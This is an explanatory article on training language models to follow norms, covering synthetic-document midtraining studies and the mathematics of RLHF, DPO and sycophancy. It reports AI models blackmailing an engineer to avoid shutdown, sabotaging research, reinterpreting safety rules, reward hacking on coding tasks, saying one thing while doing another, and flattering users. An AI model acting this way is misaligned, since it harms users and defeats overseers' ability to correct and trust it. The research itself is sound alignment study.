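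The survey isn't a perfect standard, since about 70% of the participants in a typical society were students. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy, so the high share of students probably doesn't explain the poor results. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes another study that found a Western slant, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures.

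An accurate national average would still leave out disagreement within a country. When Borah and colleagues presented their dilemmas to people in five countries, participants agreed least about situations set in their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but were poor at predicting how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

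## Documents written to teach a model values

OLMo-3 7B answered that Dana should report the true waiting time, but often entered a false one when told that it was Dana. Some developers now try to close this gap between a model's answers and its actions by training the model on documents generated to influence its behavior, before they train it as an assistant.

Like other midtraining text, these documents are a form of passive exposure. If they work, a model can learn to follow norms, as well as know them, without any feedback on its own behavior.

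### How developers make the documents

Developers usually start from a written statement of how they want the model to behave. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its statement a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. A language model then expands the statement into a large and varied collection of texts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this:

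1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, which gives several thousand in all.
3. It drafts several documents of each narrower type, with the constitution in front of it.
4. A new copy of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it to fit the constitution better.

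The instructions ask for a range of tones, so some of the documents criticise the constitution. But any quotation from Claude must be consistent with the constitution, because the model might otherwise learn that it misbehaves. The instructions also ban common names such as Chen and Johnson, to reduce repetition.

Most developers add these documents in midtraining, often mixed with ordinary text. The collections range from about five million tokens to more than five billion.

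A description of an AI can change how an AI behaves. When a base model continues a text that begins "You are an AI assistant", it predicts what such an assistant would do, based on everything it has read about AI, including novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers about how this might happen. If the model then acts on that prediction, it makes the prediction true. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developers intended. Kutasov and colleagues found a hint of it in Claude Sonnet 4, which was much more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

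### Reading about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens. Only the text about AI differed. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Each document describes an AI in a high-stakes situation and explains why it rejected the alternative to what it did. The AI behaves well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

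The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals while appearing faithful. The researchers had generated the documents from 2,671 of the questions and held out the rest, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

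| Text about AI | Base model, questions matched to the documents | Base model, textbook questions | After assistant training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to questions none of them covered. Adding them helped more than removing the existing discussion of AI. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45%, which suggests that it had no strong tendency either way and that the documents gave it one.

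Documents could also teach bad behaviour, but timing mattered. When the researchers added the documents about badly behaved AI only in the final billion tokens of training, the base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time. Documents about good behaviour, added at the same point, lowered the rate to 1%.

The last column of the table gives results for models that had all gone through the same assistant training and were instructed to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". Without that instruction, the rates were 13% for the model trained on the good documents and 35% for the ordinary one. The assistant training used example answers and then pairs of answers, one better than the other. Both came from existing collections, so these models never received feedback on their own output.

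This was a fairly easy test of whether the effect lasts, because the safety examples in the assistant training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the questions concerned AI deception and power-seeking. More thorough assistant training might have closed the gap. OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, finished assistants of about the same size, scored 8% and 13% on the same questions with the same instruction.

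The test also measures knowledge of norms more than compliance with them. A model that picks the honest option has predicted what a good assistant would do, without having to give up any goal it is pursuing. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their models were too small to carry out long tasks on their own.

### The same examples, different lessons

Documents may also affect what a model learns from later examples. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, as the nursery teacher's objections did. A learner given an explanation first could know which rule to look for.

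Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on conversations in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before this training, the researchers gave each copy a different set of documents. One set explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values.

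Both models were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these preferences less strongly.

The last comparison is important because a model trained on many documents about affordability might favour cheap things even without training on the cheese conversations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore measured how much more the conversations affected a model trained on the documents than one that was not. Suppose the conversations make an ordinary model 5 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper option, and a model trained on the documents 20 points more likely. The documents have then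 added 15 points to the effect of the conversations.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, which gave twelve comparisons. The extra effect was clear in six of the comparisons, marginal in one and undetectable in five. In Llama, it appeared for pro-American values but not for affordability. Exposure to such documents can change what a model learns from an example, but it does so unreliably at this scale.

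### Explaining the reasons

Parents often explain why when they correct a child. Developers can put reasons into training documents without waiting for the model to do anything wrong, and two groups have tested whether including reasons helps.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving when it worked independently. In their best-known test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down. It also learns that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Similar tests tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

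The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of an assistant resisting this kind of temptation, which reduced its average misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of its choice, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the improvement came from how it explained its choices.

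In a third set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, with misbehaviour at about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

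Explaining the rules might help just because it makes the text longer and more detailed. Li and colleagues controlled for this by writing three specifications with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. The researchers generated documents from each specification and trained models on equal amounts of text.

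Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's. The reasons were particularly effective against one fault, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule stated without its purpose is presumably easier to reinterpret, because it doesn't show which readings would defeat that purpose.

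### From documents to actions

The blackmail test measures conduct better than a multiple-choice question does, because the model has to write and send emails, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on fictional stories and documents about the constitution, and then on a small set of general conversations. It resorted to blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents.

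Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary but difficult conversation, and the narrator described how it stayed calm or set a boundary. The stories were not about blackmail, but roughly 12,000 of them reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are not sure whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

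In the experiments by Li and colleagues, documents worked best when combined with examples. The examples were simple conversations, with none of the long independent work that the test required.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B: misbehaviour | Qwen3 32B: misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

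Without the documents, Qwen2.5 also needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well. However, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents when given up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, so the documents may mainly matter when examples are scarce.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit would survive reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The three versions started ahead of the fourth and stayed ahead. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically erase what a model has learned from documents, although the rewards in this test encouraged the same sort of behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model learning to cheat if its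 training rewarded cheating.

A model rewarded for exploiting flaws in how its work is graded can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could prevent this wider misbehaviour while the model still learned the exploits. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented the exploits as acceptable because they help developers find and fix the flaws. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

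### Effects that faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues in a training process closer to a commercial one. Researchers prepared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. One trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through math and coding problems, with rewards for correct answers. None received safety training that might have hidden the effect of the documents.

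On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but all three chose the aligned action much more often than in the earlier study, and the differences between them were smaller. The content of the documents mattered less as the tests became less similar to the documents. In conversation, the version trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tasks the models carried out independently, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

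If documents about bad behaviour improve a model's conduct as much as documents about good behaviour, the model can't simply be imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more prominent, which may have helped the models learn good habits later. Tice and colleagues similarly found that the model that saw documents about bad AI throughout its training behaved better than the ordinary model once both had become assistants (see the table above).

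The blackmail test was one of two exceptions among the conversational tests. In that test, the version trained on documents about good AI did better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, which is consistent with Anthropic's result.

Ordinary assistant training can also weaken the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions. On questions about animal welfare, the model met 77% of the criteria, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further training on 5,000 unrelated example answers, both models scored 52%.

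The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, which makes the disappearance of the advantage more striking. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think their effect may have been less durable than that of Tice and colleagues because their model was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started with base models. The kind of later training may also matter. In a separate experiment, training on example answers greatly reduced the model's concern for animals, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not.

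### A charter the model could recite

Baines and colleagues looked more closely at how later training can override what a model has read. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some documents described a charter for doing this fairly. For example, a crew had to be skilled enough for the voyage, and among qualified crews, those with fewer voyages that year had priority. Other documents described an AI that chose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. Because the world was fictional, the models could not have learned its rules in pretraining.

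The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. It trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents and related text, then on general assistant examples, and finally on 8,192 examples of the task. In every task example, the charter and profit pointed to the same crew, so the examples did not show whether the model should choose by charter or by profit. The test used cases where the two pointed to different crews.

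| Documents the model had read | 8,192 neutral examples | 164 of them replaced by examples favouring profit | 164 of them replaced by examples favouring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The figures measure how often the model chose the crew that the charter required. With neutral examples, reading had a very large effect. Changing only 2% of the examples removed most of this effect. A version trained on a billion tokens of documents and related text hardly did better, at 17%.

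The 2% figure makes the model seem more easily swayed than it was. The other 8,028 examples didn't show what to do when the charter and profit conflicted. Only the 164 did, and all of them favoured profit. A sensible learner might follow them too, just as a child who walked past a mess and heard one objection would know the nursery's rule. Such examples can have a large effect. In the middle row, 164 examples favouring the charter raised compliance from 37% to 77% in a model that had never read about it.

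#### Saying and doing

The model that now chose profit could still explain the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on the rules, asked how it would pick a crew, and described everyday conflicts between rules and profit. In one, a fairness policy says that a supplier should get the next order, but another supplier is cheaper. Its answers were nearly the same as those of the model that followed the charter 90% of the time, so someone who only talked to the two models probably could not have told them apart.

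As the crew required by the charter became more expensive, the model with the 164 profit examples chose it less and less, while the model with neutral examples kept choosing it. This resembles the gap in the sticker experiment only in behaviour, since the first model had nothing to gain from the money and had learned from its examples to choose by price.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. The researchers rewarded another model, Gemma 4 26B, for its own answers to the neutral cases instead of having it imitate examples. When the model answered without reasoning first, having read the charter made a difference of only about 8 percentage points. When it reasoned first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

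Anthropic's results suggest that what models say and what they do are more closely linked. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that answered open questions about the constitution well also tended to blackmail less. But they too found a gap, since their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A model can apparently learn a character's values from documents without fully treating the character as itself.

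#### Rules without demonstrations

Developers hope that documents will cover situations for which they have no examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the charter's seven rules about choosing crews from the final examples, although the documents explained all seven. This time the examples clearly favoured the charter. The model followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not it had read the documents. It followed the two omitted rules 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it had not. In Gemma 3 27B, the difference was smaller, at 37% against 26%.

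Even this improvement came partly from demonstrations, because about half of the charter documents contained worked cases. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions, reading the documents helped both models less. For a smaller model, they removed the worked cases for every rule from the documents and then used neutral examples. That model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for a model whose documents included the cases and 22% for one that had read unrelated text.

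Further examples can weaken a rule that they never contradict. In another experiment, the researchers invented a version of Python with unusual rules, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. After training on documents about it and on general instruction-following, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the rules in 75% of the tests that called for them. It then trained on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that used other unusual rules but none of these four, and its use of the four fell to 50%. The model may have treated their absence as indirect negative evidence, as a child might infer that "runned" is wrong from never hearing it.

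### Why the studies disagree

The favourable and unfavourable studies differed in several ways at once.

| Study | Model | Test | Training after the documents | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Multiple choice, close to the documents | General assistant training | Large |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Independent office work | Examples that agreed with the documents | Large |
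| Kutasov and colleagues | Small and medium Claude models | Independent office work, not described in the documents | General conversations, then rewards for harmlessness | Large |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | From multiple choice to independent tasks | Rewards for correct answers, with no safety training | Small near the documents, inconsistent elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion | Choices in the world of the documents | Neutral or conflicting examples | Large, then mostly lost |

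Model size is not a good explanation, because Baines and colleagues found no effect in a 4-billion-parameter model and the strongest effect in their largest model. If anything, documents seem to work better on bigger models, as long as nothing later contradicts them.

How closely the documents match the test explains part of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI used the same kind of document and got results in the same direction on the same questions. OpenAI's negative results came from tests that Tice and colleagues had not tried. But the match between documents and test can't explain Anthropic's success, because Anthropic's documents did not discuss blackmail.

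Training on Anthropic's documents may have generalized further because they described a whole character and its reasons, while the others mostly described an AI making one choice in one situation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's results offer some support for the importance of character, since their documents worked better when they presented compassion as a trait of AI assistants than when they only argued for animal welfare. But stories about virtuous AI did little to improve the models that Tice and colleagues trained, perhaps because those models were small or because the stories were mostly plot and scenery.

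Later training explains more of the pattern than any other factor. The documents had lasting effects where later training supported them or left the matter open, and lost much of their influence where it rewarded other things. Baines and colleagues showed this within a single set-up when they repeated the office-work experiment from Li and colleagues. Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time when it was trained on the documents and then only on examples of good conduct. When 2% of the examples showed bad conduct, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% of the examples showed bad conduct, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as a model with no special training.

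On the most favourable reading, this is all that documents need to do. Developers also choose the later training and can make it agree with the documents. The documents then help the model draw the right lesson from otherwise ambiguous examples, and they limit the damage from a few bad ones. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) follows the method of Li and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than Llama 8B, and reports that fine-tuning on conversations gave the model traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

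One reason for scepticism is that developers can't check every task in a large training run, so some tasks will reward a model for something slightly different from what they want. The charter experiment suggests that a small number of such tasks could change a model's conduct while it goes on endorsing the old rules. Geodesic Research, the group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, now writes that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through commercial training. None of these experiments trained a model on Anthropic's documents and then gave it OpenAI's reasoning training, so they don't show whether the effects of richer documents would survive rewards unrelated to good conduct.

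## How RLHF turns reactions into conduct

Documents influenced a model much less once later training rewarded it for something else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of such reward-based training, and the stage of training most like being corrected. Its mathematics is simple enough to show what a reaction can add to what a model has learned from reading, and when it can add almost nothing.

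### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, and then judged the model's own answers.

The fine-tuned model wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, one for each pair. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer A a score r_A. The scores predict the contractors' choices through this formula:

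P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. The penalty for each comparison works as in pretraining, with the contractor's choice in place of the next token. If A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the contractor chose A and 1.31 when the contractor chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

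Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The size of a difference reflects how often raters prefer an answer, not how strongly. If 73% of raters slightly prefer the shorter of two answers, and in another pair 73% are appalled by a lie in one answer and prefer the other, the preferred answer scores 1 point higher in both cases.

In the last stage, the model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm then adjusts the model to maximise this quantity:

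average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the model now gives, where π(y) is the current probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is its probability before this stage. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on divergence, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started. OpenAI included the penalty because a model that changes too much can produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

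The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations almost three quarters of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

### What has changed since 2022

Hired raters' preferences are now only one source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several criteria for the reward, including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's Model Spec, and popular with users. AI models also do much of the rating, often by comparing answers with written principles. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022.

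In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a maths answer earned a reward only if it matched the known solution. Checks of this kind cannot measure manners or loyalty, so for most norms the reward still comes from people or from models that learned from people.

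Many developers have also replaced the 2022 training algorithm with one called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

It is uncertain how much this stage matters for norms. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the released ones when facing ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and chances to cheat on a programming task. The result surprised the team, which does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. Demonstrations can also pass on the effects of earlier feedback,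 since OpenAI takes some of them from existing models. If reinforcement learning shaped those models, a new model can learn the same habits by imitation.

### Exposure multiplied by feedback

If training could reach the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, the model would give each answer y with this probability:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor, π_ref(y), reflects what the model learned from exposure, which includes pretraining, any midtraining and example answers. The second factor is the effect of feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives several training methods from this formula.

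With only two possible answers, the formula is easy to derive. Let p be the probability of the norm-following answer, p₀ its starting probability and d its lead in reward. Raising p slightly earns reward at the rate d. It also increases the divergence penalty, at a rate of β times the change so far in ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. The best p is the one at which the two rates are equal:

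p/(1−p) = p₀/(1−p₀) × e^(d/β)

Feedback therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever they were at the start.

Suppose a model answers questions for a used-car dealer, and a customer asks about a car that has been in an accident. Before RLHF, the model admits the accident with a probability of 0.01 and avoids the question with a probability of 0.99. The honest answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.2, so training multiplies the odds of the honest answer by e^(1/0.2) = e^5, or about 148. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, and the model now admits the accident with a probability of about 0.60.

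The same lead has very different effects at other starting points and other values of β.

| Starting probability of the honest answer | After feedback, β = 1 | After feedback, β = 0.2 | After feedback, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

A lead of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer honesty, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. When β is 1, training multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds. When β is 0.2, it multiplies them by the raters' odds raised to the fifth power. A low β can therefore turn a moderate majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Where raters have no preference, the factor is 1 and the model keeps the habit it learned from text.

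#### When there is nothing to reinforce

If the honest answer starts at a probability of one in a million, even perfect training with β at 0.2 raises it only to about 1 in 6,700. Real training would probably do worse, because the reward model can score only the answers that the language model writes. A language model that gave one answer to each of 31,000 such questions, the number of prompts OpenAI used in this stage, would produce a 1-in-100 answer about 310 times but would have a 3% chance of producing the one-in-a-million answer even once.

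Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, cite proofs that, in the worst case, a learner that starts from such a model needs roughly as many samples as it takes to come across the good answer, however it uses comparisons.

Developers can avoid the problem by adding exposure first. If documents or example answers raised the probability of the honest reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, the same feedback would raise it to 13%.

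The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding honesty about cars may therefore make honesty about houses more likely, even if the model has never produced an honest answer about a house. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. A one-in-a-million chance is a serious obstacle only if the model has no similar behaviour elsewhere to build on.

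### How far the score depends on the learner

RLHF scores a model's new answers using human judgments of earlier ones. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT concerned answers from models that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The contractors finished judging those answers before reinforcement learning began. The reward model, trained on their judgments, then scored new answers they had never seen, much as an assistant might grade essays after studying the examiner's old marks.

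In Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, each exchange ends once the model receives its score, so the model cannot ask what was wrong or try to repair a misunderstanding. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. The small models trained on predictions of caregivers' reactions learned under much the same conditions.

Feedback based on a fixed set of judgments becomes less reliable as the learner changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. A smaller model learned to predict the larger model's preferences and then supplied the feedback. Its predictions became less accurate as the learner's answers moved away from those in the original comparisons. Judged by the larger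 model, the answers first improved and then got worse, although the learner was still training on the smaller model's feedback.

Developers can update a reward model's fixed judgments by asking people to compare the latest language model's answers and training a new reward model on those comparisons. A parent updates her feedback without planning to, because she reacts to the child's current behavior.

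The model keeps its new probabilities after training stops, even without further reward, whereas the toddlers who had earned cubes for helping did so less once they no longer received them.

### Stored answers and fresh answers

Developers can also train on comparisons without letting the model write anything. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the formula for the ideal model. Rearranged, that formula gives the reward as β · ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, the constant cancels:

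P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β · ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

The language model can therefore replace the reward model. Training adjusts the language model until this formula matches the recorded preferences, usually by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In standard DPO, the preference pairs are fixed before training, and often another model wrote the responses in them. This is passive exposure for the model being trained, like a child overhearing another child being scolded.

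#### Which works better?

Lanchantin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, training separate copies for chat and for maths. Some copies trained on stored answers that the model itself had written before training began. Others wrote new answers at every training step or every ten steps.

| Answers used in DPO | Chat: share of comparisons won | Maths: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
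| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Stored before training | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Renewed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Renewed every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Fresh answers helped greatly in chat and moderately in maths. Unlike the maths result, the chat result may partly reflect tastes shared by the AI model that supplied the rewards and the one that judged the results. The reward model also favoured long answers, though the test corrects for length. The difference was still large with another AI judge, at over 60% for fresh answers and under 40% for stored ones.

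#### Why fresh answers help

Fresh answers might help because they are more varied, because they are better, or because they match what the learner currently tends to say. Tang and colleagues tested these explanations on four collections of human preferences. They trained one learner on its own fresh answers and saved every answer and judgment. They then shuffled these records and gave them to a second learner that started from the same model.

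This is close to a yoked control, and the second learner usually gained little, although it did nearly as well as the first on one of the four collections, which came from conversations with chatbots. Variety can't be the main explanation for the first learner's advantage, because both learners saw the same answers. Quality doesn't explain it either, because even much better stored answers, taken from a fully trained model, didn't close the gap.

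When the second learner received the data in the original order, it became a copy of the first, apart from tiny differences caused by the hardware. It had no influence over the answers, but at every step they were the answers it would have given. This kind of training therefore depends on feedback that matches the learner's current tendencies. Learners usually get that match by causing the feedback themselves, but they don't have to. Researchers can't run the same test with babies, because no two start out identical.

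*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) shows what can happen when a program learns from another program's behavior instead of its own. The study adapted a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only that kitten developed normal vision. In the computer version, one program played Atari games and a second learned from exactly the same experience in the same order, but started with different random weights. The second program generally failed to learn to play well.

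Even a copy of a skilled game-playing program got worse in most games when it kept learning from the original's play. The researchers think the copy came to overestimate the value of moves the original seldom made, and couldn't correct those estimates because it never tried the moves itself. These programs learned by estimating the value of each move, which most RLHF methods don't do in the same way, so the result supports the general point but doesn't establish it for language models.

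Tang and colleagues also found that learners trained on stored answers became better at telling which of two stored answers people preferred, and were right 60% to 70% of the time. Learners trained on fresh answers did no better than chance at this, but they wrote better answers. Similarly, the small models trained on caregivers' reactions produced better sentences but scored no better on grammar tests. Learning to recognise good conduct from examples may therefore do little to make a model produce it.

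#### How fresh is fresh enough?

Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why a model learns faster from fresh answers. Each round of training makes good answers more common, so the next round's comparisons contain more information about them. In their simplified setting, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the model's error to ε is proportional to 1/ε² if all the answers come from the starting model, and to ln(1/ε) if the answers are fresh. For an error of 0.01, these terms are 10,000 and about 4.6, each multiplied by a factor that depends on how rare good answers were at the start.

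The theory assumes that the source of the preferences always applies the true standard correctly and is always available to judge new answers. Kim and colleagues also designed a way to choose the answers in advance so that two rounds are enough. Carefully selected data can thus replace some of the repeated interaction.

In practice, developers often compromise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the current model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst before the cycle repeats. Lanchantin and colleagues got equally good maths results when the model generated new answers only every 100 steps.

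*OffSeeker* (2026) argues that agents can learn to carry out long research tasks without making expensive new attempts during training. Its developers had a fine-tuned model attempt every task several times, asked an AI judge to grade the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 comparisons. The model learned from its own stored attempts, so the training data still matched its behavior in part, though less closely than new attempts would.

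### How agreement earns reward

Feedback strengthens whatever raters prefer, including things they prefer for bad reasons. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

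The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the model's users, so they were closer to a live partner's reaction than a hired rater's judgment. This made the reward worse in at least one respect, because a thumbs-up records how a reply feels at the time. A user who enjoys being told to quit a job may regret quitting a month later. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

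#### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with false beliefs. The formula for the ideal model shows how a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model's behavior. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false statement 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.2. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 65% of the time.

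The average reward can also mislead. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.3, and the rest are so charming that they score 1. Agreement then scores lower than correction on average, and a developer who checked only the averages would expect it to become less common. With β at 1 it does, falling from 20% of answers to 19%. With β at 0.2, it rises to 79%, because the model now gives mostly the charming answers.

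If raters favour whichever side the user has taken, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even when the data contains equal numbers of users on each side of a dispute. The risk is fairly low for a model that already gets the answer right and almost never agrees with a wrong one, because training has little agreement to reinforce.

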